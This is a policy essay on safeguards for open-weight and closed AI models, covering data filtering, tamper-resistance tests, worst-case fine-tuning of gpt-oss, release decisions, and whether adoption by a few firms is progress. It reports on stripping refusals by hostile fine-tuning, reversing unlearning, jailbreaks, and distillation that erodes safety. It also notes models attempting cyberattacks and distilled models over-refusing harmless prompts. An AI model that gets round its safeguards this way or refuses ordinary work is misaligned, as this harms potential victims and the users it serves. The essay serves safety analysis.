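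Later work suggests that filtering still works as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. The effect grew with model size, and the largest filtered models needed about 7,000 times as much computing power as unfiltered models to reach the same level in medicine.

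OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. Besides removing hazardous documents, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found that the two did about equally well in biology. A developer can therefore truthfully report cutting back risky data and get little protection from it. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, since half of a very large collection still leaves plenty to learn from.

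Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It seems to work for precise scientific knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of its training data, but it has not reliably stopped models from producing toxic text or attempting to comply with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues consider its usefulness for cybersecurity an open question, because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. A better filter on the original data also might not have prevented GLM-5.3's gain in cyber skill over GLM-5.2, because that gain came entirely from training after the main run.

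### Training models to resist tampering

Another approach is to train the finished model to resist later attempts to remove its safeguards. Some methods simulate such attempts during training, and others, called unlearning, try to erase dangerous knowledge. Inventors of these methods often report that a model can withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best result in other teams' tests is only several hundred steps. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 training examples could reverse unlearning.

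The broadest test of 2026, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026), confirmed this poor record. It subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. Five were versions of Meta's Llama 3 to which researchers had added special defences. *TamperBench* scored harmful answers from 0 to 1, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Without this rule, an attack could appear to succeed by producing a model that agreed to everything but was too damaged to be useful.

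For every model, including the defended versions of Llama 3, the most effective attack produced a score above 0.74. A defence might still be worth having if it forced attackers to try many approaches before one worked, but it would only slow down a determined attacker.

Hossain and colleagues mainly tested whether models refuse, and did not test models that lack the relevant knowledge. Their results therefore count against tamper-resistant refusals but not against data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that combining the two kinds of defence, by adding circuit breaking to a filtered model, made it more resistant to some attacks than either technique alone.

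### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

If a safeguard may not survive release, a developer can test what the model could do without it. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

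Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars to spend on computing but could not build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss until it almost never refused, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI kept all these versions private.

The biology version improved considerably, partly because it had stopped refusing. It scored below OpenAI's o3 on three of four internal tests and one point above it on the fourth. SecureBio, a non-profit that ran outside tests, found it about level with o3 on average. That was reassuring because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The cybersecurity version barely improved on the original, and neither could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

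OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered versions of gpt-oss did not reach the High capability threshold. Another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. These findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

Wallace and colleagues did not give other open models the same hostile training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated the danger of those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they may have underestimated the danger of gpt-oss itself, because their training data was limited, they used fairly simple tools, and they didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

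They also warn against relying on comparisons with earlier releases. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can say that its release adds little, even as the series reaches a dangerous level of capability. A fixed threshold such as High avoids this problem, provided the developer doesn't move it.

The same procedure would be more useful for today's stronger open models. GLM-5.3 is about as good as Claude Fable 5 at finding software flaws, so a worst-case test could plausibly have led Z.ai to decide against releasing the model. The company has published no such test.

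### Release decisions as safeguards

A developer has full control of a model only until it releases the weights. In a staged release, the company first offers the model through its own service or to selected users, watches for problems, and publishes the weights later. This protects people only if the developer is prepared to change its plans because of what it learns. Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3. Moonshot also launched Kimi K3 before releasing its weights, and in between, the British and American institutes reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot still released the weights that month.

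Some technical measures fall between releasing a model fully and keeping it closed. A developer can keep part of a model on its own server, but every answer then requires communication between the two parts, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the withheld part. Encryption could in principle let people hold a model that they can't use without the developer's help. Casper and colleagues say that current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, whereas GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

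Holding back the strongest model is much more common. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba have done this while releasing weaker models. Their reasons may be mainly commercial, but the effect on misuse is the same. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* contrasts American companies with Chinese ones that share their best models. It concludes that Beijing did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Beijing effectively left the decision to release those models to the companies.

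Withholding a model delays access to its capabilities only until open models catch up. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap between frontier and open models as a period in which defenders can prepare. The gap was four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders given early access by Anthropic to Claude Mythos Preview used such a period to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

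Developers can also attach conditions to hosting, such as the security review in GLM-5.3's licence, but these don't affect people who run the model privately.

### What open-weight developers report

Casper and colleagues searched the technical reports and model cards of ten model families for any mention of safeguards designed to remain after the weights are released. They chose the most popular 2025 release from each of the ten leading organisations on Hugging Face, as of October that year.

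| Model | Developer | Country | Filtering of training data for safety | Tests of altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | US | full section | no mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | US | paragraph | separate paper |
| Nemotron Nano | Nvidia | US | paragraph | no mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | US | paragraph | no mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | US | 1–3 sentences | no mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | China | 1–3 sentences | no mention |
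| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | China | no mention | no mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | China | no mention | no mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML, a university group | China | no mention | no mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | South Korea | no mention | no mention |

None of the ten documents mentions tamper-resistant training, staged release or a way to trace copies of the model. Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may use a technique without mentioning it. They left out guard models because users can switch them off.

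All five American developers mention filtering, compared with one of the four Chinese developers. But the table shows how much each developer wrote about filtering, not how well it worked, and some of the passages concern data used later in training, where filtering may be less durable. The pattern is less clear for image and video generators, where Alibaba and the German company Black Forest Labs mention filtering for safety, while Stability AI, Tencent and Lightricks do not.

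A developer that reports filtering its data may have removed something other than hazardous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing personal data and sexually explicit material, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the frontier developers that mentioned filtering harmful content said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

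The sample is now more than a year old and doesn't include Meta, Mistral or Moonshot. Z.ai's entry would look different today because of GLM-5.3's staged release. The empty column for tamper-resistant training is understandable because the methods don't yet work well. That explanation doesn't apply to worst-case testing, which OpenAI has shown a developer can do. A company able to train a leading open model should be able to run at least a simpler version.

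### The safety case for openness

The case for open weights is that outsiders can inspect a model, repair its faults and use it to defend themselves. Casper and colleagues accept much of this and favour a mixture of open and closed models. They add that closed weights can concentrate power in a few companies.

There is good evidence that open weights help outside researchers inspect models. DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier, and some of UK AISI's own safety research requires access to weights. *TamperBench* would have been impossible without open models. With a closed model, the developer decides which researchers can access the weights. However, Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers impose legal terms or technical barriers that hinder good-faith safety testing.

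Anyone who finds a fault in an open model can train a corrected version without waiting for the developer. This helps people who want a safer model, but it is a weaker argument for open models where misuse is concerned, because an attacker will keep the faulty version. When a closed developer fixes a fault, the fix reaches every user of its service at once.

AI models do help defenders find vulnerabilities, but they don't always need open weights to do so. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, many of medium or high severity, in 269 software projects, according to *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). Z.ai announced this two weeks before it released the weights. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes OpenVuln, a service Z.ai also launched that uses the model to scan code.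 Anthropic's partners found their 10,000 vulnerabilities with a closed model.

Openness most helps defenders who are not on any company's list of trusted partners. They can run the model privately, without sharing their code or facing refusals, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the attack on its systems. Open models also tend to be cheaper, for attackers as well as defenders. UK AISI spent about $85 on one long simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.6, and estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

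Whether defenders gain more than attackers probably depends on the subject. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) says that AI can shift the balance in either direction, and cites a study which found that attackers currently have the advantage in biology. A software company can send out a fix within days of learning about a flaw, but a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. The argument for openness is therefore stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. Data filtering has also worked best in biology, so a developer could remove the most hazardous material from an open model's training data and keep most of the model's usefulness to defenders, though it would be less useful to legitimate biologists. No comparable filter yet exists for cyber skills.

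## Whether adoption by a few firms counts as progress for the field

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for most of the safety work that outsiders can check. Whether their work counts as progress for the whole field depends on what progress means. It could mean that researchers know how to do more than before, that the typical user is better protected, or that the worst outcomes are less likely, such as a criminal finding a model that can and will help shut down a hospital's network. One careful company can add to what researchers know, but it can't protect people who use other companies' models or stop a criminal from choosing one of those models.

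### Best shot, sum and weakest link

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a similar problem with public goods, which benefit everyone in a community whether or not they helped provide them. Economists had usually assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members contribute. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that sometimes only the largest or only the smallest contribution matters. In the formulas below, *xᵢ* is member *i*'s contribution and *X* is the amount everyone gets.

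| Rule | Formula | When it applies | Matching claim about AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | *X* = max *xᵢ* | One success is enough for everyone | Researchers know how to do more |
| Summation | *X* = *x₁* + *x₂* + … + *xₙ* | Every contribution adds to the total | The typical user is better protected |
| Weakest link | *X* = min *xᵢ* | Each member is responsible for one link of a chain | The worst available outcome is less likely |

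Knowledge follows the best-shot rule because once one laboratory publishes a method, the others don't have to discover it again. The protection of the typical user is closer to a sum, with each company weighted by how many people use its models. The weakest-link rule fits the worst outcome because a criminal needs only one model that will help. That rule applies only among models capable enough to do the harm, since a model that can't write a working cyberattack is no use to an attacker even if its refusals are weak.

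People tend to contribute too little to a public good because they benefit from what others provide. Hirshleifer also found that this problem is worse under the best-shot rule than under the summation rule, and milder under the weakest-link rule, where anyone who contributes less can lower the amount available to everyone, including themselves.

In a short correction published under the same title, Hirshleifer (1985) explains how much two people contribute under the weakest-link rule. Each has a maximum they would give however much the other gave, and both give the lower of the two maximums. By this logic, a laboratory that cared only about the worst outcome would have no reason to be much more careful than its least careful capable competitor. The leading companies used similar reasoning when they weakened their pledges to pause. They still do far more on safety than DeepSeek or Mistral,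 so they presumably have other reasons to be careful, such as customers, lawsuits and regulation.

Hirshleifer's encouraging result may not apply to AI, because it assumes the weakest contributor suffers when the total falls. A developer may lose little when someone uses its model to attack a bank in another country.

### The three rules applied to the safety index

Whether the overall scores in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index show progress depends on which of the three rules is used. The table compares the winter 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, with the summer 2026 edition, which added Mistral.

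| Companies counted | Best | Sum | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025, all eight | 2.67 | 12.45 | 1.56 | 0.98 |
| Summer 2026, the same eight | 2.66 | 11.14 | 1.39 | 0.47 |
| Summer 2026, all nine | 2.66 | 11.47 | 1.27 | 0.33 |

Under the best-shot rule, almost nothing changed in the half-year between the editions. Under the weakest-link rule, the result fell by about half for the same eight companies, or by about two-thirds with Mistral included. The mean fell by about a tenth without Mistral and by nearly a fifth with it. The plain sum rises whenever the Institute adds a company with any score above zero. Adding Mistral raises the summer sum from 11.14 to 11.47 without any company acting more safely. The mean therefore represents the typical company better.

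Most of the decline happened outside the leading group. The average for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fell by 0.04 points, while the average for the other five companies fell by 0.24.

None of the overall figures rose, so the rules differ only in how large a decline they show. For current harms, one of the index's six domains, someone could accurately report an improvement, a decline or no change, depending on the rule. Converted to points, the best grade rose from 2.3 to 2.7 and the lowest stayed at zero. The mean for the same eight companies rose from 1.36 to 1.44, but fell to 1.28 with Mistral included.

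These scores grade companies' practices, not risk, so DeepSeek's fall from 1.02 to 0.47 doesn't mean that its models became twice as dangerous. The index also changed slightly. According to the Future of Life Institute, the summer edition added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and had seven reviewers instead of eight. Disclosure may also have affected the scores. xAI answered the Institute's survey in winter but not in summer, and its score fell by 0.52. Meta answered in summer but not in winter, and its score rose by 0.22, the only rise among the eight companies.

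The company with the lowest grade doesn't necessarily pose the greatest risk, because the index doesn't adjust for what a company's models can do. For cyberattacks, DeepSeek is more plausibly the greatest risk than Mistral, because its V4 Pro nearly matched Claude Fable 5 at finding software flaws.

### Who uses which models

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, most of them presumably on ChatGPT. A month later, PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* that Google's Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users. Many people use both, but OpenAI and Google clearly serve a large share of AI users. They scored 2.28 and 2.01 in the summer index, so any weighted average of the two is around a C.

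Software developers who choose models through the marketplace OpenRouter behave very differently. Its users processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Six of the top nine models were Chinese and handled 53% of those tokens. The other three were American and handled 9%, and models outside the top nine handled the rest. A year earlier, only one of the top nine was Chinese.

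Two of the three most-used models that week were from DeepSeek, and the third was from Z.ai. The average of those companies' index scores, weighted by the tokens each handled, is 0.52, an F. The typical user of a chatbot app and the typical request on OpenRouter therefore depend on developers with very different grades.

刘 (2026) reports in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* that Anthropic's Claude models took the largest share of spending on OpenRouter in most categories of work. In coding, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. Customers seem to send bulk work to cheap Chinese models and pay American companies for many of the harder tasks.

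Download figures vary even more, because researchers count different things. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading open language models. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American ones had 723 million. The Chinese share was 56%, up from 29% a year earlier. Stanford HAI gives Chinese developers only 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads for the year to August 2025, slightly ahead of the American share of 15.8%. It counts every model on the site, including image generators and models that individuals uploaded. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records, which remove duplicate downloads, and describes the public counts as less precise.

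These figures are weak evidence of where dangerous capabilities end up. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three-quarters of downloads, and Alibaba's Qwen family for more than 80% of the Chinese total. The Chinese models most likely to help with a serious cyberattack are far larger. Lambert and Brand also compared models with others of similar size and found that two large American ones, gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, were downloaded unusually often, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 were downloaded less than expected. The Chinese lead in downloads thus comes mainly from small models that people build into other products.

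The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated three American companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the three used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. The committees' chairmen say companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The chairmen have a reason to stress the risks, since they want the United States to build up its own open models, but their explanation is plausible. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, reports that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and scored the same on a general index of capability.

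A customer who contacts a company's support desk may be talking to a Chinese model without knowing it. The company may have added its own filters to protect the customer, but outsiders rarely learn whether it has. The House committees found much of the use hard to track, since people can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on inside other products. Nobody can therefore calculate an accurate average for the typical user. The high end of the range, where nearly everyone uses ChatGPT or Gemini, becomes less realistic as more companies build on downloaded models.

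### How long the leaders' safeguards hold back a capability

Safeguards at a few companies can still affect the worst possible outcome while only those companies have a dangerous capability. How long that lasts depends on how far behind other developers are.

UK AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, based on when each reached similar results. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it had only a few such simulations.

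The estimate could be wrong in either direction. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly shorter. The gap might also grow, because two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that UK AISI had recorded, and open developers had yet to repeat them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's combined cyber score. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3's ability to build a complete attack without human help comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier.

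The order of events matters more than the exact number. Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, and Anthropic offered it only to selected defenders. Anthropic's restrictions did much to determine who could use this ability for a few months, until Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 and made it available to anyone with suitable hardware.

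Defenders can use the interval to scan software with the restricted models, as those with early access to Mythos Preview did, then write fixes and persuade customers to install them. UK AISI also points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations invest in basic security and in defences that use AI. A software company can do a great deal in five months, but a hospital with old equipment may not manage to install the fixes in that time. Systems that remain unpatched after a fix is released can be easier to attack, because the fix reveals where the flaw was.

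If the lag between closed and open models stays about the same, defenders get a similar head start on each new capability. The leaders' safeguards then delay the worst outcome each time but don't rule it out. This delay helps only if the safeguards hold during those months, since an attacker who can jailbreak the newest closed model doesn't have to wait for an open one. UK AISI's estimate of the lag covers only cyber skills, and the lag in biology could be quite different.

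### The case for counting concentrated adoption

There is some reason to count adoption by a few companies as progress under each of the three meanings. The methods they publish add to what every researcher knows. Their apps reach more than a billion people, so improving how ChatGPT responds to suicidal teenagers helps more people than the same improvement at a small developer. They also build the most capable models, and safeguards matter most on a model whose capabilities users can't get elsewhere.

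Concentration also makes it easier for governments to act. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended on national security grounds within days of its public release in June 2026. The order could work because one company controlled access to the model. A similar order to Z.ai would not have removed the copies of GLM-5.3 that people had already downloaded.

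Attackers don't always pick the least protected model. Semafor relays a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were planning attacks mostly with closed models. Convenience may explain this, since using a phone app takes much less skill than running a large model on rented hardware. If many dangerous people behave this way, better safeguards at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic will stop some of them even though open alternatives exist.

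A smaller advantage is that other developers can learn from the leading companies' public mistakes without repeating them, as long as those companies keep publishing. OpenAI and Anthropic have published jailbreak results, withdrawn or changed safeguards after criticism, and described incidents involving their own agents.

### The case against

If one model refuses a request, an attacker can try another. Late in September 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, which ran on a DeepSeek model. No improvement to Claude's or ChatGPT's refusals would have made that tool less useful. The committee also estimates that someone could strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars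 of computing.

The Nigerian and South Korean reports suggest that real misuse lies somewhere between the summation and weakest-link rules. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction includes a formula for such cases:

*X* = *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + … + *wₙxₙ*

The contributions run from the smallest, *x₁*, to the largest, *xₙ*, and each *w* is a weight. The formula gives the ordinary sum if every weight is 1, and the weakest link if *w₁* is 1 and the others are 0. Putting most of the weight on the smallest contribution represents the case where most attackers, but not all, find the least protected model.

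In an invented example, three equally capable models block 10%, 90% and 95% of harmful requests. If attackers divide themselves equally among the three, the models together block 65%. If 80% of attackers use the least protected model and the rest divide themselves equally between the other two, the models block only 26.5%. In that second case, raising the worst model from 10% to 50% would add 32 percentage points, while making the best model perfect would add half a point. This difference explains why someone who expects attackers to switch models will give little credit for further improvements at the leading companies.

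The leaders can also reverse their practices. Four of them have already weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and the reversals go well beyond safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each dropped an earlier ban on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Some of those decisions may have been reasonable, but they still make it risky to treat a practice as a permanent gain for the field when four or five boards could abandon it within a year. If many developers had adopted the practice, one company's decision to drop it would matter less.

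This objection applies less to knowledge than to practice. If Anthropic stopped using its classifiers, its published account of how they work would still be available. The argument that concentrated adoption eventually helps everyone therefore depends heavily on whether other developers use what the leaders have learned.

### How safeguards spread between developers

Publication has spread training methods such as Constitutional AI, which MiniMax adopted from Anthropic. Sharing tools has also spread safety techniques, as with UK AISI's testing software and the guard models that anyone can download.

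Safety frameworks have spread much less. Four of the nine companies in the summer index still had none, and a lack of knowledge can't explain this, because any company could have adapted the framework Google DeepMind first published in May 2024. A framework may oblige a company to delay a profitable release, whereas training a model to refuse to help with obvious crimes costs little and helps with regulators and customers. The practices that spread most easily seem to be those that companies have commercial reasons to adopt anyway.

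Safety might also spread by accident through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. A student that copies Claude's answers might copy its refusals as well. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used networks of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models to train on. When the committees' chairmen opened their inquiry in April, however, they warned that distilled models could reach American customers without the safeguards of the original, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*.

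Experiments mostly support the chairmen's worry. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes student models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests. After distillation on harmless tasks, they followed instructions better but also complied with more harmful requests. The prompt format affected how much safety they lost. The effect appeared across several model families, but the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, and full retraining might produce a larger or smaller effect.

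Training a model to copy another model's safe answers can make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained student models on safe answers from OpenAI's o1-mini and found that the students became easier to jailbreak. Jailbreaks had worked on o1-mini only 3.1% of the time. The researchers hypothesize that the students magnified the teacher's small weaknesses.

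*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found a more mixed result for models distilled from a teacher that reasons at length. The students protected private information better, with the leak rate in one attack falling from 97% to 50%. But they also refused 32% of harmless ethics prompts, compared with 0.5% for similar models without that training. A developer who distils a careful model may therefore get a student that is more careful in some ways and less useful or less safe in others, and can't know which without testing it.

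Classifiers could have a different effect, because a company that collects a closed service's answers will get few examples of cyberattacks if the service blocks them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain Kimi K3's weak cyber skills. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored 32.2% on the browser attacks in ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. Those models ran without their system-level safeguards, so their scores reflect skills that a company collecting answers through the public service would seldom have seen.

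If this conjecture is right, Anthropic's classifiers limited what a competitor's downloadable model could do, and users couldn't simply switch that limit off. This would be one of the best arguments for counting adoption by a few firms as progress for the field, because one company's safeguard would have reduced risk where protections are weakest.

But the evidence for it is thin. GLM-5.2 scored even lower than K3, at 24.4%, so K3 was not unusually weak for an open-weight model of its time. The ordinary lag could explain most of the gap, especially as the closed models had made large jumps only three months earlier. The timing also weakens the accusation about Fable specifically. Fable 5 had been public for less than seven weeks when Moonshot launched K3, and Anthropic had received the order to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release. Moonshot could have used answers from older Claude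 models instead.

Any such protection would probably be temporary. Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 through further training alone, and Moonshot could presumably do something similar for K3 without help from Claude.

A laboratory could test the conjecture more directly by training two identical student models on answers from one of its own models, one on answers collected with the classifiers on and the other on answers collected with them off, and then comparing their cyber skills. The explanation would be credible if the student trained on answers collected with the classifiers on did as well in general but much worse at building attacks. It would be more credible if distilled models were also unusually weak in other subjects that the classifiers block, such as dangerous biology.

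### Facts that would change each side's verdict

People who count concentrated adoption as progress should become less confident if investigators regularly find that attackers turned to open-weight models after closed ones refused them. One series of bank breaches doesn't establish that pattern. A shorter lag between closed and open-weight models should also count against their view. If open-weight models caught up in one month instead of five, most organisations would have no time to install fixes, and the leaders' restrictions would achieve little beyond their own services. Those restrictions would also achieve little if outside testers could reliably break the newest closed models in the weeks after release.

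Those who discount adoption by a few firms should change their minds if developers with weak safeguards began to copy the demanding practices as well as the easy ones. It would be strong evidence if a Chinese developer published a threshold, found that its model had crossed it and kept the weights private. So would a method of filtering training data that worked for cyber skills and that several open-weight developers adopted. Laws could weaken the objection that firms can reverse their commitments. California already requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but a company can still rewrite its framework, so a law that fixed some of the thresholds would weaken the objection more.

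Better records of misuse would help settle the matter, but they will cover closed models more fully than open-weight ones. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on malicious users it has caught and removed, which it can do because their requests pass through its servers. Nobody has a similar record for models run on private machines. Investigators learn about such misuse only when an attacker leaves the software behind or talks about it. Reports such as the one about Boko Haram may therefore make closed models look more popular with dangerous users than they are, and a count of known incidents would need to allow for this before either side could rely on it.
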